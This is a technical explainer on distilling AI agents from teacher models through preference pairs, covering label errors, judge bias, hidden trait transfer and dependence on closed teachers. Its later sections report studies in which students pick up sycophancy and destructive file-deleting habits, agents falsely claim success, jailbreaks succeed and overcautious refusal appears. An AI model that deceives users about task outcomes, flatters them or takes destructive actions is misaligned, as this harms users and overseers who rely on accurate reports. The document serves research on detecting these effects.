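When the only data is a fixed set of teacher trajectories and the environment is unavailable, preference pairs at the teacher's states are the practical choice. They suit short tasks and tasks where a mistake can't be undone, because they train the student to avoid the first mistake. Replayed prefixes are an alternative if the teacher's token probabilities are available.

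For longer tasks with a working environment, it is better to start by having the teacher take a few steps from points in the student's failed attempts, which also works with a closed teacher. Mixing teacher and student turns requires more teacher calls but helps most when the student is still too weak to get far by itself. Full on-policy distillation makes sense when the teacher is open and remains reliable on the student's histories. The teacher is more likely to remain reliable when the two models are close in ability and the tasks are short.

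Reinforcement learning is the better choice when the environment can easily check success, the student already succeeds sometimes, and the trained agent will have enough steps to correct its mistakes. It is also the natural choice when no available teacher can do the tasks the student still fails.

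## Can the student learn the teacher's style or errors instead of better actions?

Yes, if the teacher writes every preferred trajectory and the student writes every rejected one, the student can lower its loss by learning to tell the two writers apart. It can also learn errors from mislabelled pairs, for example when a check passed a failed attempt or a judge favoured a familiar style. Most of the evidence on style comes from single replies, while most of the measured label errors come from agents.

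### When the author gives away the label

Suppose the teacher opens every step of the mug purchase with a short command, such as "Search for red mug", and the student opens every step with a paragraph of deliberation. The openings predict the preference label perfectly, even though they are unrelated to the mug's colour. The student can therefore widen the DPO margin by writing short commands. Once the margin reaches 5, the factor that scales the pair's gradient is about 75 times smaller than at the start, so the pair does little to correct the purchase itself.

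*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) compared a teacher's trajectories with the base model's on identical prompts and found a large difference in style. The teacher's plans averaged 9 to 14 words, while the base model's averaged about 65. A classifier using only word counts told the two apart perfectly in every run.

Curci and colleagues extend their bullet-point example for single replies to a general formula. If a share $p_c$ of the preferred replies and a share $p_r$ of the rejected ones have some feature, a guess based on that feature alone is right with probability

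$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more data from the same two models doesn't weaken the cue. An average over the whole dataset can also hide it. Suppose the stronger model uses headings in 90% of its maths answers and 10% of its letters, and the weaker model does the reverse. If the dataset has equal numbers of each task, both models use headings half the time, so headings look uninformative. But within either task, the presence or absence of headings identifies the preferred reply 90% of the time.

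Curci and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on formatting features of maths answers, such as bold text and hash marks, but not length. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random preferred answer above a random rejected one, was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where guessing gives 50%. During DPO, students ranked pairs from two fixed models correctly about 27% more often than judged pairs, yet improved less on benchmarks. This is consistent with a style shortcut, although judged labels are also noisier and therefore harder to fit.

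For agents, the varied action formats that Chen and Yuille use reduce this risk.

### Safety training with a stronger model's replies

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the largest reported harm from pairing a stronger model's replies with the student's own in *More is Less*. They worked with single replies and six students of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained each student with SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then with DPO on 10,000 safety prompts. They kept the prompts the same and changed the source of the replies.

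The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of 100 jailbreak prompts that drew a reply GPT-4o rated as maximally harmful. For the last two columns, a reward model picked the best and worst replies.

| Student | GPT-4o's reply over the student's | Larger open model's reply over the student's | Best over worst from 11 models | Best over worst of the student's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
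| Llama-2-7B | 53 | 47 | 25 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 50 | 30 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30 | 33 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52 | 62 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 66 | 69 | 30 | 27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66 | 68 | 39 | 29 |

On average, attacks succeeded 54% of the time after students were trained on GPT-4o's replies and 14% after they were trained on their own. But on general prompts, the source of the data changed each student's benchmark average by no more than about two points.

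The comparison between GPT-4o's replies and the student's own changes both who wrote the replies and how they were labelled, because GPT-4o's reply was automatically labelled the better one, while the reward model ranked the student's. Only the last two columns share a labelling method, and their averages are 22% and 14%. Using a single author therefore does have an advantage, but a smaller one than the headline result. The advantage also depends on the measure. For all six students, the pool of 11 models did best or tied for best on a cruder measure based on keywords.

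Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to superficial cues. With GPT-4o's replies, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier separated preferred from rejected replies with hardly any overlap. Across all the datasets, attacks succeeded least when preferred and rejected replies were moderately easy to separate. The student could rely on style when the replies were too easy to separate, and it learned little about safety from pairs that were too hard to separate.

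But the researchers couldn't identify the cue. They started with pairs that contrasted a human-chosen reply with one of the student's own, which gave an attack success rate of 51%, and removed one difference at a time. The rate was 49% when they matched average lengths, 60% when they removed formatting marks, and 53% when they matched relevance to the prompt. The student may have used a combination of cues, or the cause may lie elsewhere.

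One possible explanation is that the preferred replies are too unlike the student's own writing. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training in which human-written refusals, which the student was unlikely to produce itself, made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. The developers then used a system prompt to make the student write the refusals itself, and both problems went away. Excessive refusal is the opposite of falling for a jailbreak, but in both projects it was safer to train on the student's own text.

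### What same-source pairs cost

If one model writes both items in a pair, authorship can't reveal which one is preferred. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) compared such pairs with pairs from mixed sources for training chat models. The table gives each student's length-adjusted win rate against a GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark.

| Preference data | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
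| None | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Both replies from the student | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Both from Gemma-2-9B | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Both from Mistral-7B | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral, ranked by a reward model | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| The same replies, with Gemma's always preferred | 13.3 | 10.3 |

The last two rows use the same replies. The reward model preferred Gemma's in about 70% of pairs, so always preferring Gemma's changed roughly 30% of the labels. This halved the smaller student's score and left it worse than before training. The students also picked up Gemma's habits, such as using more emojis. Always preferring Gemma's replies makes the label depend on which model wrote the reply, and it also makes more labels wrong, so the experiment doesn't show which did more harm.

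The same-source pairs had another advantage that may explain part of their lead. Each one combined the replies that the reward model scored best and worst out of five, while the mixed pairs used one reply from each model.

The objection to same-source pairs is that a weak student, such as one that never buys the right mug, can't supply a good preferred trajectory, even if the styles match. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred response. The two Gemma rows suggest a compromise in which the teacher writes both responses. For an agent, these could be one successful and one failed attempt by the teacher. This preserves the quality of the preferred trajectory and removes the authorship cue, but the teacher's failures may differ from the student's.

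Huang and Goyal also propose a way to choose pairs from replies that already exist. They score each possible pair by

$$\frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{e + p + 1},$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the reward model's scores for the better and worse reply, $e$ is the number of token edits that turn one into the other, and $p$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the student. A high score means a large difference in quality with few other differences. Selecting the highest-scoring pairs improved results both for replies from one model and for replies from two. For whole agent trajectories the formula would need changing, because a fifteen-step loop is many edits away from a five-step purchase, and the loop is exactly what the student should unlearn. It suits competing actions at the same step better.

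A fixed pair of models doesn't always cause trouble. *Olmo 3* gained several points from one, so an obvious difference in style can be a warning sign but doesn't prove damage. Its developers also removed mentions of other AI developers from the preferred replies for its reasoning model, so that the student wouldn't learn to misidentify itself, but they didn't filter the rejected replies. Any mentions left there give the student another way to tell which reply was rejected, though learning to avoid them does no harm.

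### When the label is wrong

A wrong label trains the student to repeat a mistake or avoid a good action. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same weight. If a share $\varepsilon$ of otherwise similar pairs is reversed at random, the average gradient shrinks to $1 - 2\varepsilon$ of its size without errors, which is 80% when 10% of the labels are wrong and 40% when 30% are. Systematic errors are worse because they teach the student something false. If a check doesn't cover the mug's colour, the student learns that colour doesn't matter.

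Wrong labels did little harm to the maths student that Lee and colleagues trained. In their science tests, the correctness of the rejected answer seemed to matter slightly more than that of the preferred one. Students scored 57.3% and 57.1% when the rejected answers were wrong, and 56.7% and 56.6% when they were right. These differences are tiny, but they suggest that developers should check rejected answers as well as preferred ones. Wrong labels may do more harm when training agents, because an agent that buys the wrong mug fails its task even if its reasoning was good.

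#### How often judges pass failed attempts

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports how often automatic judges mark failed trajectories as successful for agents that operate websites. The rate was at least 45% for the judge from the WebVoyager benchmark and at least 22% for the newer WebJudge. The paper also cites AgentRewardBench, a set of 1,302 trajectories graded by experts, on which no judge exceeded 70% precision, meaning that at least 30% of the trajectories each judge accepted had failed.

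How many bad trajectories enter the data also depends on how often the teacher fails. If the teacher succeeds on a share $s$ of tasks and the judge accepts every success and a share $f$ of failures, the share of accepted trajectories that failed is

$$\frac{(1-s)f}{s + (1-s)f}.$$

| Teacher's success rate | Judge passes 45% of failures | Judge passes 22% | Judge passes 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 47% | 17% |
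| 50% | 31% | 18% | 5% |
| 80% | 10% | 5% | 1% |

A judge that works well enough on easy tasks can still fill the data with failures on hard tasks, where the teacher's help matters most.

Rosset and colleagues reduced the rate to between 1% and 8% with a more elaborate judge. It writes its grading criteria before it sees the trajectory, because a model that writes them while reading the trajectory tends to fit them to what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and checks separately for side effects, such as an unrequested warranty in the basket. The new judge also uses a newer model than the other two judges, which may explain part of the improvement.

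Their judge scores the outcome and the quality of the agent's actions separately. If the teacher finds the red mug but a login page blocks the purchase, the outcome is a failure even though the actions are sound. A developer who looked only at the outcome could label this trajectory as rejected and teach the student to avoid a good search.

#### Convincing failures and lucky successes

Agents often report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied 9,876 trajectories from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. These false reports made up 3% of failures in telecom tasks, but 45% to 48% in domains where only the agent operates the tools. Judges detected them poorly. For the same amount of human review, a simple classifier based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many false reports as the best judge did.

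A judge that reads only the request and the agent's closing message can't detect a fault that leaves the message unchanged. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) demonstrated this by inserting single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. For four kinds of fault that left the final reply unchanged, a 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the original, correct runs just as often because its input was identical, so these rates don't show that it detected the faults. When told to check each step, the same model caught every one of these faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs. That perfect score probably won't carry over to real tasks, which are messier than this scripted one.

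An agent can also succeed by accident. If the mug's page has red preselected, an agent that never checks the colour still buys the right one, and an outcome check marks its trajectory as preferred. Running the same task with blue preselected would expose this, but there are too many such details for a developer to vary them all.

Programmed checks make mistakes too. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-analysis task in which the agent computed the right averages and rounded them to two decimal places. The benchmark marked the answer wrong because it expected unrounded numbers. Programmed checks still usually do better than language-model judges. For *OpenComputer* (2026), people graded 120 trajectories of computer-use agents. A programmed check that read the application's state agreed with them on 113, and a language-model judge agreed on 95.

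### When the judge favours its own kind

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. Suppose GPT-4o is both the teacher that buys mugs and the judge of the results. If it favours its own style, it will prefer some of the teacher's trajectories for their style alone, and DPO will then train the student to copy that style.

Pisupati and colleagues tested whether judges favour agents from their own model family. Two agents, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-235B, handled retail requests, and Qwen3 also did data-analysis tasks. GPT-OSS-120B, at low and high reasoning effort, and Qwen3-235B then judged every step, seeing only what had happened up to that point. No judge flagged fewer errors in its own family's steps to a statistically significant degree.

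This result is encouraging but limited. The two agents differed in ability, which could hide a bias or be mistaken for one. People reviewed only the errors that judges had flagged, so they didn't count mistakes that a lenient judge missed. Looking for an error in one step also depends less on taste than choosing between two whole trajectories.

The judge's ordinary mistakes were a bigger problem. Human reviewers fully agreed with 49% of the 1,131 errors it flagged. In another 26%, the judge had found a real error but explained it badly, and in the remaining 25% there was no error. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to high cut its share of false alarms from 41% to 16%. A developer who builds step pairs from such flags would reject many sound actions.

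*BabelJudge* (2026) lists other weaknesses in how judges evaluate agents: preferring longer trajectories, missing calls to tools that don't exist, and missing wrong arguments in a call. In the mug example, missing a wrong argument would mean overlooking that the agent had selected "blue".

#### Preference leakage

A related bias appears when a developer evaluates the student after training. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Preference Leakage* that a judge overrates students that learned from the judge itself or from a related model. This can make a poor training recipe look good, though it doesn't make the student worse.

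GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of the student was trained on each set of answers by SFT. The three models then judged the trained copies against each other on single replies. The leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher judges with the average of its win rates under its own teacher and the other teacher. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, the average is 50%, so its win rate under its own teacher is 20% above that average. The score is the mean of this inflation for the two students, which is also 20% here.

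| Condition | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Teacher and judge are the same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |
| Same model, used to label pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

These figures are for a Mistral-7B student and the GPT-4o and Gemini families. Leakage was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so its size depends on the models. It grew steadily with the share of synthetic data in the training set, with no safe threshold.

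The low DPO score of 5.2% may understate leakage in most agent recipes. In that experiment, the teacher compared responses and supplied the labels for DPO, while SFT used answers the teacher had written. Most agent recipes train on the teacher's trajectories in both stages, first through SFT and then as the preferred responses in DPO.

Style accounts for part of the bias. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the replies to remove their style before judging, the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' replies, but a small trained classifier correctly identified which of the three teachers a student had learned from in 82.4% of cases. Asking a judge whether it recognises a student is therefore a poor test for leakage. Bias was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths problems. An agent benchmark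 can avoid the bias by checking a purchase directly, but not when it asks a model to grade a financial report.

### Checks to run before training

The quickest check is a style classifier. Curci and colleagues used logistic regression on eleven simple formatting features and tested it on held-out prompts. For agents, the features could include the words written before each action, the opening word, punctuation and the syntax of tool calls. They should exclude which actions the agent took, because those ought to differ. The developer should run the classifier separately for each type of task, since opposite habits in different tasks can cancel out in the overall score. If it scores far above 50%, the developer can put both responses in each pair into the same format, add more generators, or use more pairs in which one model wrote both responses.

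A high score shows that a shortcut exists, but the student may not use it. To check, the developer can hold out some pairs in which the student succeeded and the teacher failed. If training gives the teacher's failed trajectories a larger gain in log-probability than the student's successful ones, the student has probably learned to favor the teacher's trajectories whether or not they succeed. A training loss that drops almost to zero within a few steps is an earlier warning.

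A program should judge whether the agent succeeded wherever the environment records the result. For the mug, it would read the order, check the colour and price, and confirm that nothing else was bought. The developer should first try the program on a few near misses and a few correct purchases, including one with a correct answer in an unusual format.

Where no such record exists, the judge should come from a different model family than the teacher and the student. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking agents' procedures, used a judge unrelated to any of the agents. Another judge, from a third family, should grade the trained student. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) separated labelling from evaluation in this way for a ranking task, but noted that the two judges may still have learned from the same text.

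The developer should also test the judge on pairs of correct trajectories and damaged copies, and subtract the share of correct trajectories it flags from the share of damaged copies it flags. Simple agreement rates can mislead. In *AgentLTL*, a judge and a programmed check both assessed whether the evidence supported the agent's answer, and they agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 trajectories. But both returned "no" most of the time, and two independent graders that returned "no" at the same rates would have agreed on about 75% by chance.

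Finally, someone should read a random sample of pairs in full, without knowing which model wrote which trajectory. If they find no wrong labels in 100 pairs, the true error rate is probably below 4%. The annotators for *Counsel* took 20 to 30 minutes to review each trajectory with flagged errors, so reading 100 pairs of similar trajectories could take 65 to 100 hours. A developer with less time can read 30 random pairs and then the pairs on which the judge and the program disagree. The random pairs give a rough error rate, and the disagreements help to find the causes of the errors.

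## Which traits, limits and dependencies come with a stronger teacher?

A student can pick up traits from its teacher that no single training example shows, even when every pair has the right label. The teacher also limits what the student can learn by imitation. If another company owns the teacher, that company can change it, withdraw it or forbid its use for training. The transfer of hidden traits is the best documented of these risks, with experiments on both chat models and agents.

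### Habits that the data doesn't show

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, an effect in which a student acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) telling it to love wolves.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
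3. Train the student with SFT on 10,000 of these answers, without the teacher's system prompt.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student. In the best of eight settings, the student named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training and 50.4% afterwards. The figure fell to 12.9% when they removed the default system prompt that the student had seen in training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on. However, they used one learning rate throughout, and the effect does appear under full training with a tuned learning rate and far more data.

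The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same base model, and a short calculation suggests why. Let $\Delta_T$ be a small change to the base model's weights that gives the teacher its trait. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student starts from the same weights and takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its weights change by

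$$\Delta_S \approx \eta J^\top J \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step never points away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises a general proof of this by Cloud and colleagues. A student whose base model differs from the teacher's has a different $J$, so the product can have either sign.

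Using a teacher from another model family therefore reduces this transfer of traits but doesn't eliminate it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of topics. Changing families also rules out convenient teachers, such as a larger model from the student's own family or an older copy of the student.

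### Traits that preference pairs carry

A judge can pass a trait to the model being trained without writing any of the training data. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had Qwen2.5-7B write five number lists for each prompt. A second copy of the model, acting as the judge, scored each list by how much more probable the list became when a system prompt told the judge to love cats. The highest-scoring list became the preferred response and the lowest-scoring list became the rejected one.

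After DPO, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control student's, and 7.9 points lower when the labels were swapped. The effect was weakest for pandas. The main experiment used the judge's probabilities, so it is weaker evidence about judges that only write a verdict.

Choosing a subset of ordinary preference data can have a similar effect. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, score each existing pair by

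$$w = \log\frac{p(\tau_w \mid u, z)}{p(\tau_l \mid u, z)} - \log\frac{p(\tau_w \mid u)}{p(\tau_l \mid u)},$$

where $p$ is the teacher's probability and $z$ is a system prompt that describes the trait. A high score means that the trait would make the teacher favour the preferred reply more strongly. Each pair may look innocent because its link to the trait is tiny, but many tiny pushes in one direction add up.

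Suppose each pair moves the student by one unit, of which 0.02 is in the direction of the trait and the rest is in random directions. After 25,000 pairs, the movement towards the trait adds up to 500 units. The random parts mostly cancel and add up to only about $\sqrt{25{,}000} \approx 158$ units.

Hu and colleagues used this score to select 25,000 of 740,000 chat pairs for either sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or malice. They trained five students on each selection with DPO. The traits transferred even to the four students unrelated to the model that had scored the pairs, so using a different model family does not reliably prevent transfer through selected preference data.

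#### A trait in real training data

Olmo 3's chat model became more sycophantic during DPO, although nobody intended to plant a trait in its preference data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the 7-billion-parameter model 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways. The table shows how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

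| Preference training after SFT | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| All of Olmo 3's preference data | 32% |
| Only pairs with Qwen3 32B's reply over Qwen3 0.6B's | 35% |
| The same pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

Qwen3 32B gives in to such challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Blank and colleagues argue that when one model writes every preferred reply and another writes every rejected one, the score that best explains the labels is $\log(p_C/p_R)$, where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the two models' probabilities for a reply. Putting that score into the formula for DPO's ideal model gives

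$$\pi^*(\tau \mid u) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid u)\left(\frac{p_C(\tau \mid u)}{p_R(\tau \mid u)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The student is thus trained to exaggerate the differences between the two models. With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so a reply that the preferred model is 1.2 times as likely to write as the other model gets about six times the weight. Real training stops well short of this theoretical optimum, but the pattern fits the results. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy rates.

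Filtering the preference data didn't fix the sycophancy. Only 4% of the data was multi-turn conversations, and a search found no example of a model giving in to a wrong correction. Blank and colleagues used the model's internal activations to find the pairs most closely linked to sycophancy, but removing up to 60,000 of them made little difference. A random 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a filter would have to discard most of the data.

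SFT on the preferred replies alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other contrastive methods produced an increase at least as large as DPO's. Choosing replies from a pool of 23 models with a judge also kept the increase to less than half. This requires paying for the extra models and the judge, and it only reduces the problem, because the more capable models tend to be more sycophantic and also win more comparisons. Measuring the trait in both models before pairing them costs less, but the developer has to know which trait to measure.

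### Unsafe habits in agent data

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* tests agents, though with SFT rather than preference pairs. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B teacher on 150 tasks in which it deleted files or closed accounts. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as reading files or producing reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 word patterns, such as "purge" or "wipe".

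A student with the same base model trained on the remaining data. It then faced ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, where it could either delete something or choose a reversible action. The control student's teacher had trained on the same 150 tasks, but with reversible actions instead of destructive ones.

| Model | Chose a destructive action in its plan | Destroyed something when it could act over several turns |
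|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Control student | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the biased teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

A language model that audited the filtered plans removed only one of 1,200. Students trained on the remaining plans still chose a destructive action 41.8% of the time. This is higher than the original rate, but the rise is probably noise, since the original rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. According to *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, students might learn the habit from which tasks survived the filter, which removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans. But the habit also passed to 14- and 32-billion-parameter students when the filter kept most of the plans, so the effect doesn't require heavy filtering.

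Using a Qwen student with the Llama teacher reduced the effect without removing it. The average rate of destructive choices rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, although in one of three runs it fell to 3.6%.

These results are a serious warning, but they come from a teacher that was deliberately given an extreme bias. The training examples were also single plans of about ten words, rather than long trajectories with responses from an environment. Students almost always obeyed an explicit instruction not to destroy anything, so clear prohibitions and limited permissions offer some protection when a student picks up a teacher's habit.

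#### Looking for a trait nobody has named

The simplest check is to give the student tasks with several acceptable actions, both before and after training. For a shopping agent, one task might be a request that the agent could meet by either emptying the basket or saving it for later. Such tests take little effort, but they reveal only the habits that someone thought to test for.

Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, searches for unknown traits in training data by looking for the system prompt that makes the untrained model fit the data best. If a prompted teacher wrote the data, no other prompt should fit better on average than the teacher's own. In the number experiments, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. SALVE also found sycophancy or malice in most of the selected preference datasets, though sometimes mixed with invented details. All of these datasets were built to carry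 a trait, so SALVE's accuracy on ordinary data is unknown.

Egan and colleagues look for traits in the student's weights instead. They train the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher, each for a different task. The teacher's trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while useful skills should vary from task to task. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ measures how the changes vary, the estimated direction of the trait is

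$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}.$$

The developer exaggerates this direction to see what it does, and removes it if the behaviour is unwanted. In tests with animal preferences, removing the direction suppressed the trait with almost no loss of performance. The method needs a separate training run for every dataset and returns a direction even when there is no trait to find.

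### Does the teacher set a ceiling?

With plain imitation, it does. If the student trains on all of the teacher's attempts, its average SFT loss is

$$H(\pi_T) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

where $H(\pi_T)$ measures the randomness of the teacher $\pi_T$ and doesn't depend on the student. The second term is zero only when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, so the ideal student also copies its failures.

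A student can outperform its teacher on average if the developer filters the teacher's attempts. If the teacher buys the right mug in half of its attempts and the developer keeps only those, the ideal student buys the right mug every time. But a task that the teacher never completes adds nothing to the filtered data, however many times the teacher tries it.

In the formula for DPO's ideal model, the student moves in the direction that separates the preferred model from the rejected one, and nothing makes it stop at the preferred model's level. Weak teachers can therefore improve a stronger student, but a student can also become more sycophantic than intended. The factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ still keeps an action rare if the student almost never takes it. And if neither model ever uses the shop's colour filter, the pairs contain no evidence that the filter would help.

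A reward from the environment removes the limit set by the teacher's ability more completely, because it can rank attempts that the teacher couldn't have made. Exploration-based trajectory optimization and reinforcement learning both use such a reward. If the reward is reliable and the student sometimes finds the better action by itself, the teacher determines the student's initial ability but doesn't limit its final performance.

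### Loss of variety

An agent trained on one teacher may learn fewer ways of doing a task. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent trained by SFT on Claude's trajectories. The student used every type of action the teacher used but spread its choices less evenly. Its action entropy, a measure of that spread, was 0.41 bits lower, equivalent to choosing among about 25% fewer equally likely actions.

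This loss of variety isn't always a fault, since the student's successful attempts were also less varied than its failed ones. But the finding comes from a single teacher and student, so it doesn't show how common the loss is.

Variety matters more when several agents depend on each other. Suppose one agent buys the mug and another checks the order, and each overlooks a wrong colour 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss 1% of wrong colours. If both learned from one teacher to miss the same errors, that could rise to as much as 10%. Researchers should directly measure how often students of a shared teacher repeat each other's mistakes.

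Filtering can narrow the data further. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) warns that keeping only clean successes can remove examples of an agent noticing and repairing a mistake. It suggests keeping some failed decisions together with their corrections, which requires checking the corrections.

Using several teachers is the more general remedy, but each one adds hosting or API costs, and its action formats have to be converted into a common one. Sun and colleagues found with their search agents that mixing the teachers' data doesn't always improve the student.

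### Depending on another company's model

A closed teacher is available only through its owner's service. If OpenAI retires GPT-4o, a developer can't produce more trajectories from it or repeat earlier experiments that used it. If an owner updates a model without changing its name, preference pairs from before and after the update may differ in style and quality, and the developer may not notice.

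The teacher's owner can also restrict how customers use its output. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which carries a Reuters review from November 2026, reports that OpenAI's terms restrict using output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission. A shopping agent might not compete with either company's models, but a general-purpose agent might, so a developer needs to check the terms before generating data.

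#### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, became a diplomatic issue in 2026. On September 8, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests. The agencies list software engineering and "agentic functions" among the targeted capabilities.

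The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to its scale and to the use of proxies and shared subscriptions to get around regional blocks and terms of use. The argument in the American companies' favor is that rivals get the results of expensive research while avoiding much of the time and cost. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained this way.

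According to the statement, DeepSeek used the listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This inconsistency is a reason for caution about the specific claims, though it doesn't refute the main accusation.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. According to AsiaOne, these documents show that distillation has spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating programming agents, then used the plans to train a smaller model. AsiaOne also reports that distillation is not illegal. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting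 against intellectual-property theft.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation can achieve. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters says distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

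Experiments on small students support this distinction. A 7-billion-parameter agent matched GPT-4 on WebShop after SFT on expert trajectories, many of them from GPT-4, so a teacher's outputs can transfer a narrow skill. But SFT on a much stronger model's answers made Olmo 3's reasoning student worse. Outputs also don't show how the teacher would act in situations nobody asked it about. These experiments don't establish how much large companies have gained from distillation, since their students are stronger and their datasets far larger.

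The dispute could lower the quality of teacher data even for developers who follow the rules. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American providers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. A developer who sends thousands of similar shopping tasks might trigger this defence by mistake and receive slightly worse trajectories, which would then become the preferred examples in its training data. Checking every purchase in the environment would catch trajectories that fail, but not ones that succeed less efficiently.

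#### What independence costs

An open-weight teacher, whose weights anyone can download, removes most of this dependence. The developer can keep the exact version indefinitely and read its token probabilities, which on-policy distillation requires. But the developer has to pay for the hardware and comply with the model's licence, and may have to accept a weaker teacher that needs more attempts per success.

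But open weights don't guarantee an independent origin. If the agencies are right, several Chinese model families learned partly from Claude and GPT. Two teachers from different companies may then share habits from the same source, and using both would add less variety than using two independently trained teachers.

Stored data protects a project if its teacher becomes unavailable. Developers can filter, rebalance and reuse saved trajectories without running the teacher again, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* points out. The developer should record the teacher's exact version, its system prompt and sampling settings, the date, the version of the environment, the terms in force and the result of every check. Rejected and discarded trajectories are also worth keeping, because an auditor may later need to see what a filter removed.

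Ten thousand trajectories of 65,000 tokens each take up only about 2.6 gigabytes as plain text, so they are cheap to store. The larger expense comes later, when the improved student makes new mistakes and the developer needs fresh trajectories from a teacher that is still available and permitted.
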